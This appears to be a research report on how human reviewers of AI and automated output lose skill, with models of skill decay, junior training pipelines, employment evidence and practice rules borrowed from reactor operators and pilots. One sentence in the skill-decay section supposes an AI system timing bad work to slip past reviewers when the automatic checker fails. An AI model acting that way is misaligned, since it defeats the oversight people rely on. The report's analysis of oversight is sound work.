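The same training is much less useful alongside the strong checker, which leaves few faults for the reviewer to find. It is just as useful as before when the checker fails, but the employer expects that to be rare. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a working checker has a 3% chance of being down in the next period. The expected gain from the training in that period is therefore 0.97 × 6.7 + 0.03 × 11, or about 6.8 percentage points, with the weak checker, but only about 0.4 with the strong one.

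Skill also fades. If *K* is the staff's present skill, *q* the share that survives into the next period, and *u* the skill that new practice and training add, then

next period's *K* = *qK* + *u*.

In the illustration, *q* is 0.85, so staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless the employer restores it. The employer can pay for training or let staff do some of the routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the machine. It chooses the mix that minimises these costs plus the expected harm from missed errors, including harm in later periods. It foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error.

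Gan and Gan simulated three such employers that differ only in how good their checkers are. The table shows what happens when each checker fails after working well for a long time.

| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
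| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, staff who suddenly have to work alone detect 21.5% of errors, while people with no specialist training would detect 12.6%. The employer starts rebuilding skill immediately, and most of the gap closes within ten periods, but the errors missed in the meantime have already caused harm.

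Bainbridge thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training. In this model, the employer with the most reliable checker invests the least in training. That choice is reasonable by the employer's own standards, because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the employer with the weak checker. During interruptions, though, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Long-run averages are also a poor guide to the risk from an adversary, because anyone who could choose when to introduce an error, including an AI system trying to get bad work past its reviewers, would wait for the checker to fail.

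An employer that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, an employer that pays for 30% of the damage from missed errors detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. The rest of the damage falls on customers or the public, who have no say in the training budget.

A plan to retrain people after a failure does not solve the problem either. Suppose the work requires one unit of skill, staff lose 10% of their skill per period, and retraining takes four periods to have any effect. To have enough skill for all four periods, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units.

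The employer has other options. If the staff accept a 20% false-alarm rate during the emergency, those who had the strong checker detect 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%, but they also hold up a lot of sound work. The employer could suspend the service until the checker is running again. Or it could decide in advance to keep enough skill to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails, which would raise costs by about 15% for the employer with the strong checker.

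### When a better checker makes skill more valuable

Gan and Gan chose the numbers in the simulation for illustration, so 21.5% is not a forecast for any real workplace. How far detection falls depends on how quickly skill fades, how much effort practice takes and how often the checker fails. Nobody has measured all of these for a real team of reviewers.

The direction of the result also depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that people add independent information while the checker works, so a better checker can make some of their contribution redundant. If people mattered only when the checker failed, improving the working checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The model also assumes that everybody knows when the checker has failed. If the checker fails silently, nobody starts retraining or raises the false-alarm rate.

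In the model, human skill and the checker are always substitutes if the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Below that, they can be complements, meaning a better checker makes extra skill more valuable. This happens when the two together catch fewer than half of the errors. With a very strict limit on false alarms, most faulty items do not look suspicious enough to flag, and a little more evidence from either source can push many of them over the threshold.

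For example, take a novice whose squared d′ is 0.5 and who may wrongly flag only 1% of sound items. One unit of training raises the novice's detection from 5% to 14%, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. If the novice works with a checker whose d′ is 1, the same training raises their combined detection from 14% to 23%, a gain of 9.3 points. This extra value is small and temporary. Once the checker and untrained people can together detect at least half of the errors, further improvement in the checker again reduces the skill that the employer pays for.

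The model doesn't cover tools whose output only an expert can use. For example, a program that lists three hundred possible security holes is most useful to someone who can tell which ten are real. An employer can check for this by testing skilled and unskilled staff with and without the tool. If the tool improves d′ squared more for the skilled staff, buying a better one may be a reason for more training.

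The model also holds only if skill fades without practice, and the medical evidence for that is thin. Gan and Gan acknowledge that neither the colonoscopy nor the aviation studies show that a change in practice caused the later change in detection. They propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order, recording how much each team practises, and regularly testing everyone without the tool. Also assigning extra training at random would show whether it prevents any decline.

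### Calculators, ageing and generative AI

The record mostly doesn't support the prediction that tools will weaken the mind, which goes back at least to Plato's complaint about writing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which both found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum essay on AI oversight, that calculators took a generation to dull mental arithmetic. The essay offers no evidence for this claim.

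The largest body of contrary evidence concerns older people. A meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that digital tools damage the mind in general. It is much weaker evidence about professional skills, since a retired engineer can be mentally healthy but no longer able to find a fault in a circuit. Cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using technology, which would produce the same pattern even if technology had no benefit.

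Not every tool looks harmless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years. A tool's effect on skill may therefore depend on which part of the work it takes over. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a driver with a navigation system only has to follow the route it plans.

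Generative AI can take over more than either earlier tool, because it can choose the approach, write the argument and adapt to each request. This is the main reason to expect its effects to differ, but the evidence is still weak. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't test what people could do without AI.

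Employers ask people to check AI's work, and a skill those people have forgotten may be exactly the one they need to do it. An accountant who has forgotten long division loses little by comparison, because hardly anyone has to check a calculator's answers. The World Economic Forum essay describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when that lawyer will lose the feel for a strategic omission. A lawyer who reads every clause closely and hears about the contracts that later went wrong may keep it for a long time, since reviewing is also practice. The risk is greater if a second AI reads the contracts first and the lawyer looks only at the clauses it flags, because the lawyer then has no chance to notice a missing clause that the AI overlooked.

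## How new experts are trained when entry-level work shrinks

A lawyer who notices that an AI-drafted contract lacks a clause probably learned to do so by drafting contracts as a junior. If AI does the drafting, law firms may hire fewer juniors, and the juniors they do hire may draft very little. Either change could leave firms short of lawyers who can replace today's reviewers, though not for several years.

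### The arithmetic of supply

Gan describes the supply of reviewers with two equations. The first follows one person's skill at evaluating work, *s*:

next year's *s* = (1 − *δ*ᵥ) × *s* + *Φ*(*λ* × *e* × *h*).

Each year a share *δ*ᵥ of the skill fades, and execution work adds new skill. The amount of practice is proportional to *e* × *h*, where *e* is the share of the job that is execution and *h* is the human labour that still goes into each unit of that work. The function *Φ* converts practice into skill, and *λ* is a constant. Suppose 60% of a junior's job is execution. If AI takes over half of that execution work, *h* falls from 1 to 0.5 and *e* × *h* from 0.6 to 0.3, so the junior gets half as much practice.

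Halving a junior's practice does not necessarily halve what they learn. If the first fifty contracts teach most of what there is to know, losing the next fifty matters little. The loss matters much more if rare cases teach the most, because a junior who drafts half as many contracts will see half as many unusual ones. The effect depends on the shape of *Φ*, which Gan does not estimate.

The second equation counts senior evaluators, *S*:

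next year's *S* = (1 − *δ*ₛ) × *S* + *μ* × (the number of juniors *L* years earlier).

A share *δ*ₛ of seniors leaves each year, and a share *μ* of juniors becomes senior after *L* years. If a profession has 1,000 seniors and 3.3% leave each year, it needs 33 new seniors a year to stay the same size. If its intake of juniors falls by 30% and stays there, after *L* years it will get only 23 new seniors a year, enough to sustain 700.

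For *L* years nothing happens, because the people reaching seniority started before the cut. The decline after that is slow.

| Time since intake fell | Seniors | Checking capacity if the new seniors are also a fifth less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Up to *L* years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *L* + 10 years | 914 | 875 |
| *L* + 20 years | 853 | 785 |
| *L* + 40 years | 778 | 675 |
| Eventually | 700 | 560 |

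The last column adds the effect of the first equation, on the assumption that everyone who trained after the cut ends up with 80% of the skill of the people they replace. The 80% figure is only for illustration. The unit of capacity is one old-style senior.

The gap between the current number of seniors and their eventual number halves about every 21 years, so a short slump does limited damage. If the intake recovered fully after five years, the profession would never fall below about 954 seniors. But if the profession waits until it notices a shortage, several more years of small cohorts will already be in training, and any extra juniors it hires will take *L* years to become senior.

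In Gan's illustrative scenario, junior practice starts to shrink in 2022. If it takes six years to become senior, the first effects appear around 2028, and if it takes ten, they appear in the early 2030s. These dates simply add the training time to 2022, and the equation leaves out several ways a profession could adapt. Seniors could retire later, people could move in from neighbouring fields, and better automatic checks could reduce the number of seniors needed.

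Any theory in which juniors become seniors predicts that the number of seniors will fall after a delay. Only the first equation predicts that each senior will also be a worse judge, so a fall in seniors' average skill would be much better evidence than a fall in their number that reviewers need practice doing the work themselves.

### Scoring 19,265 tasks

To find out which jobs consist of execution, Gan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score all 19,265 task descriptions in the O\*NET database from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution). In a separate run, the model scored how far a current AI system could do each task to a professional standard. It did not see which occupation a task came from.

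| Task | Execution score | AI capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Enter tax return information into computers | 100 | 88 |
| Check finished work for spelling, grammar and format | 10 | 90 |
| Climb ladders to reach aircraft surfaces that need cleaning | 100 | 1 |
| Inspect finished dies for smoothness and defects | 5 | 6 |

Across 200 randomly chosen tasks, the scores correlated fairly well (0.81) with the average rating from four people. They also predicted the average of any three people's ratings better than the fourth person's rating did.

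Execution made up an average of 62% of the tasks listed for white-collar occupations, with core tasks counted double. The share was 73% for mathematicians, 43% for accountants and auditors, and 30% for insurance underwriters. These figures do not measure how people divide their working day. White-collar jobs with more evaluation tended to score somewhat higher for AI capability, so people who move from doing work to judging it are not necessarily moving away from what AI can do.

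If AI mainly replaces execution, growth in execution-heavy jobs should have slowed once it arrived. These jobs had grown more slowly than others since at least 2012, and Gan found no clear change after 2022. Most of the gap also disappeared in comparisons within one family of occupations, such as office support or healthcare. The slow growth therefore mostly reflects differences between these families, which could come from regulation, ageing populations or many other things besides AI.

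Between 2022 and 2025, employment fell about 5% in the group of white-collar occupations high in both execution and recorded use of Claude, while it rose 3% to 7% in the other three groups. This looks like what was predicted, but Gan could not show that the combination had a larger effect than the two characteristics' separate effects added together. The records of use also start only in late 2024, so changes in employment may have influenced how much Claude was used.

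Each occupation has a single score for juniors and seniors alike, so the scores don't show whether juniors do more of the execution. Gan assumes they do, which is plausible but leaves a gap in the argument about training.

### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

The first equation also assumes that people learn less when AI does the work. Gan and Gan point to an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that tested this directly. The 52 participants were mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone the same short coding tasks with Trio and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. All participants then took a quiz on the library without AI.

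After working with a tool that was new to them, the developers who had used AI scored 50% on average on a test of their understanding, and those who had coded by hand scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding what is wrong with code), which is the part closest to reviewing. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users by their behaviour.

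- *Low scores, averaging under 40%*: developers who had the AI write the code, who relied on it more and more as they went along, or who kept asking it to fix their errors.
- *High scores, averaging 65% or more*: developers who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, who asked for explanations along with code, or who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the result.

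The developers who asked only conceptual questions were also among the fastest. But the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Each pattern was also seen in only two to seven people. A trial that assigned the habits at random would show whether employers should teach this one.

The experiment also covers only about an hour of learning, with a quiz straight afterwards. Gan and Gan treat it as evidence about how skills form, not as an estimate of how checking ability changes over years. Some trainees may learn from AI. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the inexperienced doctors did slightly, though not significantly, better after using AI than before. They still had to steer the camera and decide about every spot the tool marked, which may be why they fared better than the developers who let the AI write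 everything.

### Employment of young workers

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Using these records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers in those occupations was stable.

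The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell short by 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, relative to less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a 19% shortfall. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

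That is much less than the 30% in the worked example. A lasting 11% cut in intake would leave a profession with about 97% of its seniors ten years after the lag ends and 95% after twenty. But hiring may have fallen by more than 11%, because employment also includes people who joined before hiring slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute most of the adjustment to reduced hiring, with little sign that firms are dismissing young staff.

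They also found that young workers lost ground mainly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. If this pattern lasts, employers will compete for people with tacit knowledge while hiring fewer of the young people who would otherwise acquire it.

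Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), as summarised by Gan, used the employment histories of about 65 million American workers to compare firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business with firms that had not. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at the first group fell by about 9% relative to the second, again because of slower hiring. The trend in senior employment did not change. Comparing firms is more informative than comparing occupations, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

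Other studies offer similar but more tentative evidence. TechInformed reports that the March 2026 labour-market study by Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and only tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, which slightly weakens the case that generative AI caused these effects.

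### Is AI the cause?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer remote work as a rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a screen, so they are also the easiest to do from home. According to Gan, when they included exposure to both AI and remote work in the same analysis of hiring, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners if no colleague can sit next to them.

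Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work and rising interest rates, and after excluding technology firms. The two results can both be true, because one concerns hiring and the other employment, and they come from different data. AI and remote work also affect nearly the same jobs, which makes their effects hard to separate, so a small AI effect in such an analysis may mean only that the data cannot distinguish the two. The gap kept widening in 2026, which fits AI somewhat better, since the shift to remote work happened years earlier.

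But Brynjolfsson and colleagues list serious weaknesses in their own evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers call the patterns descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

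Gan did not find the effect in the Current Population Survey, a national survey. Gan compared white-collar workers aged 22 to 30 with those aged 35 to 64, using 185,061 yearly observations from 2019 to 2025. After 2022, younger workers were no less likely to be employed in occupations that involve more execution or where AI is more capable. The test could have detected a difference as small as about 0.8 percentage points in an employment rate that averaged 97.6%.

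This null result is weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests. The survey assigns people to the occupation they have or last had, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer, never got hired and now works in a café counts as an employed café worker. The payroll and résumé studies both found that the change came through hiring, so Gan's test would probably detect little of it.

The second equation gives the same shortage of reviewers whether firms stopped hiring juniors because of AI, remote work or interest rates, so the cause matters less here than in the debate about jobs. It still affects which remedy would work. If remote work is to blame, bringing juniors and their supervisors back to the office might restore junior hiring, but it would not help juniors who have lost their practice work to AI.

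### Junior staff at Anthropic

Anthropic builds AI and uses it heavily, so changes in its hiring may later appear at other companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires. According to figures from the full report, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires since early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

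These percentages come from a fast-growing company. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, the number of juniors doubled, from 21 in every 100 staff to 42 in every 300. The future supply of experts depends on the number of juniors, so Anthropic may well be training more people than before. A company that made the same change in its hiring without growing would be training far fewer.

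In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, 华尔街见闻 reports. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation, according to Wilmers and colleagues. That makes sense for a company where, by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. But it is harder on graduates, who would usually have developed that judgement by doing implementation work.

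Juniors who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues. Anthropic studied its own engineers and found that they now take many questions to Claude first, and some reported fewer chances for mentoring. One senior engineer said that junior people came to them with questions less often. Answering those questions helps seniors find out what juniors have misunderstood.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public. Anthropic sells AI agents, so it benefits if investors believe that agents can replace junior staff. That is a good reason to be careful about the report's explanation, but it does not make the hiring shares wrong.

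### Young mathematicians

In mathematics, the shortage could start with junior researchers leaving academia. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the figure might be higher now.

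When young researchers leave, the share of juniors who become senior (*μ* in the second equation) falls, even if universities admit as many students as before. The survey recorded expectations, and people who say they may leave often stay. Those who felt strongly about AI may also have been more likely to answer. Still, today's graduate students are the people who would sit in 2045 on a committee like the one that checked the formal definitions for the Yang–Mills proof. In some specialities very few people can do that work, so losing even a few students would matter.

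### Who pays for an apprenticeship

Economists disagree about whether automating junior work reduces the number of future experts because they make different assumptions about where expertise comes from. Gan compares several models. In one by Ide and Talamàs (2025), people simply have different amounts of knowledge and AI changes who does what, so automating the simpler work does not reduce future expertise. In an older model by Luis Garicano, people acquire knowledge by deliberately investing in it, separately from junior work. Automating routine problems could even encourage more people to learn how to handle the exceptions.

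Two more recent models assume that people learn at work. Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) build learning by doing into a model of the whole economy, in which wages respond to the supply of workers. A shortage of senior workers should therefore push up their pay, and the prospect of higher pay gives beginners a reason to accept worse terms now.

Garicano and Rayo (2025) treat training as a choice firms make. Beginners can rarely afford to pay for training directly, so they cover its cost by doing routine work that is worth more to the firm than their wages. Suppose a junior lawyer produces research and drafts worth $90,000 a year, earns $70,000, and takes up $15,000 of a senior's time. The firm gains $5,000 a year by training the junior. If AI cuts the value of the same work to $40,000, the firm loses $45,000 a year on each junior, which it can recover only if the junior stays long enough after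 becoming useful. But a rival firm with no training costs to recover can offer the newly trained lawyer a higher salary.

The bargain could still work if AI also made experts much more productive, because juniors would have more to gain from becoming experts. They might accept a low salary for longer, or pay fees as medical students do, though this would favour people whose families can support them. A government or professional body could also subsidise training posts, on the grounds that the whole profession benefits from a supply of competent reviewers.

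Subsidies would solve the problem that Garicano and Rayo describe, but not necessarily the one in Gan's first equation. A firm could take the money, hire the usual number of juniors and have them approve AI drafts instead of writing their own. After *L* years, the profession would have enough seniors, but they would never have drafted a contract. If people learn to judge work by doing it, juniors need drafting practice as well as jobs.

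### Training reviewers without routine production

Juniors can practise on work that no client needs. Gan and Gan suggest replacing routine work with simulations, independent diagnosis and specially designed exercises. For example, a junior accountant could prepare a set of accounts that AI has already finished, then compare the two versions and explain every difference. The firm gets no extra output from this, so it has to treat the time as a training cost.

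The best evidence that such training can work comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation combined with deliberate practice (repeated, focused practice with feedback) taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training on the ward. This is encouraging because it shows that people don't always learn best through ordinary work. With a simulator, a trainee can practice the same emergency ten times in an afternoon instead of waiting for the right patient to arrive on the ward.

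The finding covers specific skills, however, and a reviewer has to deal with whatever problems come up. Gan and Gan point out that someone would have to check, task by task, whether designed exercises reproduce the range of cases that people meet in routine work. A junior who prepares real accounts for three years also comes across faults that the designer of an exercise would not have thought to include.

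*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) proposes "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which novices train with AI while human mentors make sure they use it to gain experience and not to skip it. The proposal is based on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which beginners follow explicit rules and experts respond to a whole situation without deliberating. For example, an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. On this account, a reviewer's sense that something is wrong comes from long familiarity with similar cases, and a checklist cannot replace it.

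The psychologist Fernand Gobet, one of the Dreyfus model's prominent critics, argues that it greatly underestimates the role of analysis, and that experts rely on a large store of memorised patterns to guide their search for an answer. Trainees need many cases to build up either intuition or a store of patterns, but the kind of case could differ. If Gobet is right, a reviewer might learn a great deal from a well-chosen library of past cases. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, trainees probably also need to take part in the work and care how it turns out.

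Rousse and Scapini describe their answer as exploratory, and it requires a lot of work from mentors, who also have a growing amount of AI output to review. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results give the idea some support, because their most inquisitive participants used AI and still learned the library. Nobody has yet followed trainees from an AI-assisted apprenticeship long enough to compare their own judgement with that of people who trained the old way.

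A large firm could compare ways of training juniors by assigning them at random to ordinary AI-assisted work, to the same work with a day a week of drafting by hand, or to a programme of exercises. It could then test all of them every year on documents with planted faults. This would not be technically difficult, but the interesting result might take five or ten years to appear, by which time the AI tools would have changed completely. Early tests could still show whether one group was falling behind in time to change its training.

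Exercises also need an answer key. A trainer can plant an error in a set of accounts or a piece of code and tell the trainee exactly what they missed. Exercises on a company's strategy or a patient's long-term care plan are much harder to write because there is no agreed answer. The fields where exercises are easiest to write are therefore largely the ones where developers can also train AI to do the checking. Trainees in the fields that will need human judgement for longest may still have to learn it through real work.

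## Rules and methods that keep overseers competent

Nuclear plants and airlines have relied on people to supervise automatic systems for decades, and US regulators require both reactor operators and airline pilots to have a minimum amount of recent practice. An employer whose staff check AI's work could copy these rules, but it would also have to make sure that the practice exercises the skill the staff need, which is harder than counting hours.

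### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

The US federal regulation *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning, including a full tour of the plant and all the shift handover procedures. Operators of reactors that do not generate power, such as research reactors, need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours after a lapse.

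Under the eCFR definition, a shift counts towards the quarterly minimum only if the operator fills a crew position that requires a licence. An operator can therefore meet the minimum in a quarter when nothing goes wrong, but Bainbridge argued that watching a machine is poor practice for running it. The regulations partly make up for this because, as Gan and Gan note, operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

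These requirements may change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to revise its rules on operators' licences, according to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). In September it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight to remove outdated requirements, gHale reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. They may do this in an approved simulator, so the airline need not give up any flights. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must use instruments in the poorest visibility in which the airline may land.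 The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, or asks for more manoeuvres first.

A similar rule for smaller commercial operators, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, requires the pilot to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", wording the airline rule lacks. Three landings in 90 days are also very weak evidence of how much of the rest of each flight a pilot flew by hand.

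In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to let pilots fly manually more often. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had not checked whether they did. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

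Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in low-threat environments. Its managers said pilots rarely, if ever, encountered such environments. Tests did not reliably make pilots fly by hand either. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

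Asking pilots how often they fly by hand would not have shown whether they had kept their skills. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA standard of 4.

The FAA replied that a new training rule would require manually flown arrivals and departures, among other exercises. Airlines did not have to comply until 2019, so the audit describes the system before that change. The auditors were not satisfied because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. A company that tells its staff to review some AI output unaided could easily have the same problem if it never records how often they do so.

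### Planted errors and tests without the AI

Airport security tests more directly whether screeners still notice threats. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that adds images of fictional threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. This keeps them alert when real threats are extremely rare, and gives their employer a detection rate that it could not get from real threats alone.

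Without planted errors, records of human oversight can be very hard to interpret. EDPS mentions an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or they may have checked each case carefully and found the system usually right. Adding cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong would help tell these explanations apart.

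An employer can test reviewers of AI work in the same way, by planting errors in items that experts have already verified. To find out whether reviewers could cope with an outage, the employer has to test them without their usual AI assistance, because the AI may be mostly responsible for their good results when they use it.

The employer also has to decide what result is good enough. If *α* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and *ε* the highest acceptable share of missed errors, reviewers need a d′ of at least

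*z*(1 − *α*) + *z*(1 − *ε*).

To detect 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, a reviewer needs a sensitivity (d′) of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who detects half of all errors at the same false-alarm rate, has a d′ of only 1.645. That reviewer's d′ squared is 2.71 and would have to rise to 8.56.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items can detect a gap that large, but not a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's example, when a reviewer stops practising, d′ squared falls by only about 0.37 in one period, less than half the test's standard error for that measure. Adding 300 sound items, which are usually easier to find than faulty ones, reduces the standard error of d′ from about 0.25 to 0.16. The employer can also combine results from several people or wait longer between tests.

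Planted errors only measure how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The test items should also resemble the work that staff would face in an outage. If an automatic checker fails because a company has started using an unfamiliar programming language, a test in the old language will make the staff look better prepared than they are. Experts have to spend time writing the errors, and somebody has to make sure none reaches a customer.

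Running the automatic checker on the same items takes little extra work. Repeating this with new items from current work can reveal that the checker has become worse.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular unaided tests, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The detection target would determine how much practice they need. An employer has no reason to require seven shifts a quarter if staff pass with two hours a month, but should change or add to the practice if they fail after seven shifts.

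Employers can also make everyday reviewing better practice for reviewers. EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, where time allows. This takes longer, so a team that already cannot keep up may have to do it for only a sample of the work. EDPS also cites research in which showing people the system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

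### How much skill to keep in reserve

Staff who only just meet the target when an outage begins will soon fall below it if their skill keeps fading and new training takes time to help. Let *K*\* be the skill needed to meet the target, *q*, as before, the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* the number of periods before new training has any effect. If no other help arrives, the staff must start with at least

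*K*\* / *q*^(*L* − 1).

This gives the earlier figure of 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times the minimum, for staff who lose 10% of their skill per period and wait four periods for help. The exponent is three because the first of the four periods comes before any loss. The reserve grows quickly if skill fades faster or help takes longer.

| Skill lost per period | Help after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
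|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 3.12 |

Skill here means d′ squared minus 0.25, the value Gan and Gan assume for an untrained person. A reserve of 1.37 therefore means starting with 37% more skill than the target requires, not hiring 37% more reviewers. Suppose the target is to detect half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and wait four periods for help, they must be able to detect about 60% of errors at the start.

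Staff need a smaller reserve of skill at the start of an outage if training is already under way. Suppose the requirement is one unit of skill, and trainees who started before the outage will add 0.2 units two periods after it begins. The staff need about 1.125 units at the start instead of 1.37. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, or if the outage ends before new training would have helped.

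Employers rarely know the numbers that go into the formula. They can estimate *L* from how long earlier trainees took to become competent. To estimate *q*, they need to test the same people repeatedly and record how much those people practise between tests. The 10% loss is only an example, and the colonoscopy studies do not provide a better figure.

### What a guaranteed detection rate costs

Gan and Gan used the simulated employers from their model of declining skill to calculate what it would cost an employer to guarantee that its staff could detect at least half of all errors whenever the automatic checker failed. Costs include training, practice and the expected harm from missed errors, in arbitrary units per period.

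| Automatic checker | Cost without the guarantee | Extra cost of the guarantee | Extra cost to an employer that bears 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.835 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Medium | 1.203 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Strong | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.190 |

With the weak or medium checker, an employer that bears all the harm already keeps enough skill, so the guarantee adds no cost. With the strong checker, the 15% increase mentioned earlier raises the total cost to 0.807, still far below the cost with the medium checker. In this illustration, an employer could buy the best checker, pay to keep its people in practice, and still save money.

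An employer that bears only part of the harm has less reason to pay for training. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and prevents an expected $25,000 of damage. An employer that pays for all the damage gains $15,000 from the course. One that pays for 30% of the damage saves only $7,500, so it loses $2,500 on the course even though the course prevents more damage than it costs. With the medium checker, an employer that bears less than about 3.4% of the harm never trains anyone.

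Making employers liable for more of the damage would reduce this problem, but would not guarantee competent staff during an outage. The simulated employer with the strong checker already pays for all the harm, yet its staff keep little skill because outages are rare. A regulator that wants a certain detection rate during outages therefore has to require that rate.

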